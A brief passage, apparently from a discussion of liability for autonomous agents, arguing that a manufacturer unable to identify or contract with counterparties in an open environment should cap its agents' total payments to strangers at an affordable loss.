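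In an open environment, the manufacturer may have no contract with the other party and no reliable way to identify it. The manufacturer would then have to cover the loss itself, so it should cap its agents' total payments to strangers at an amount it can afford to lose.
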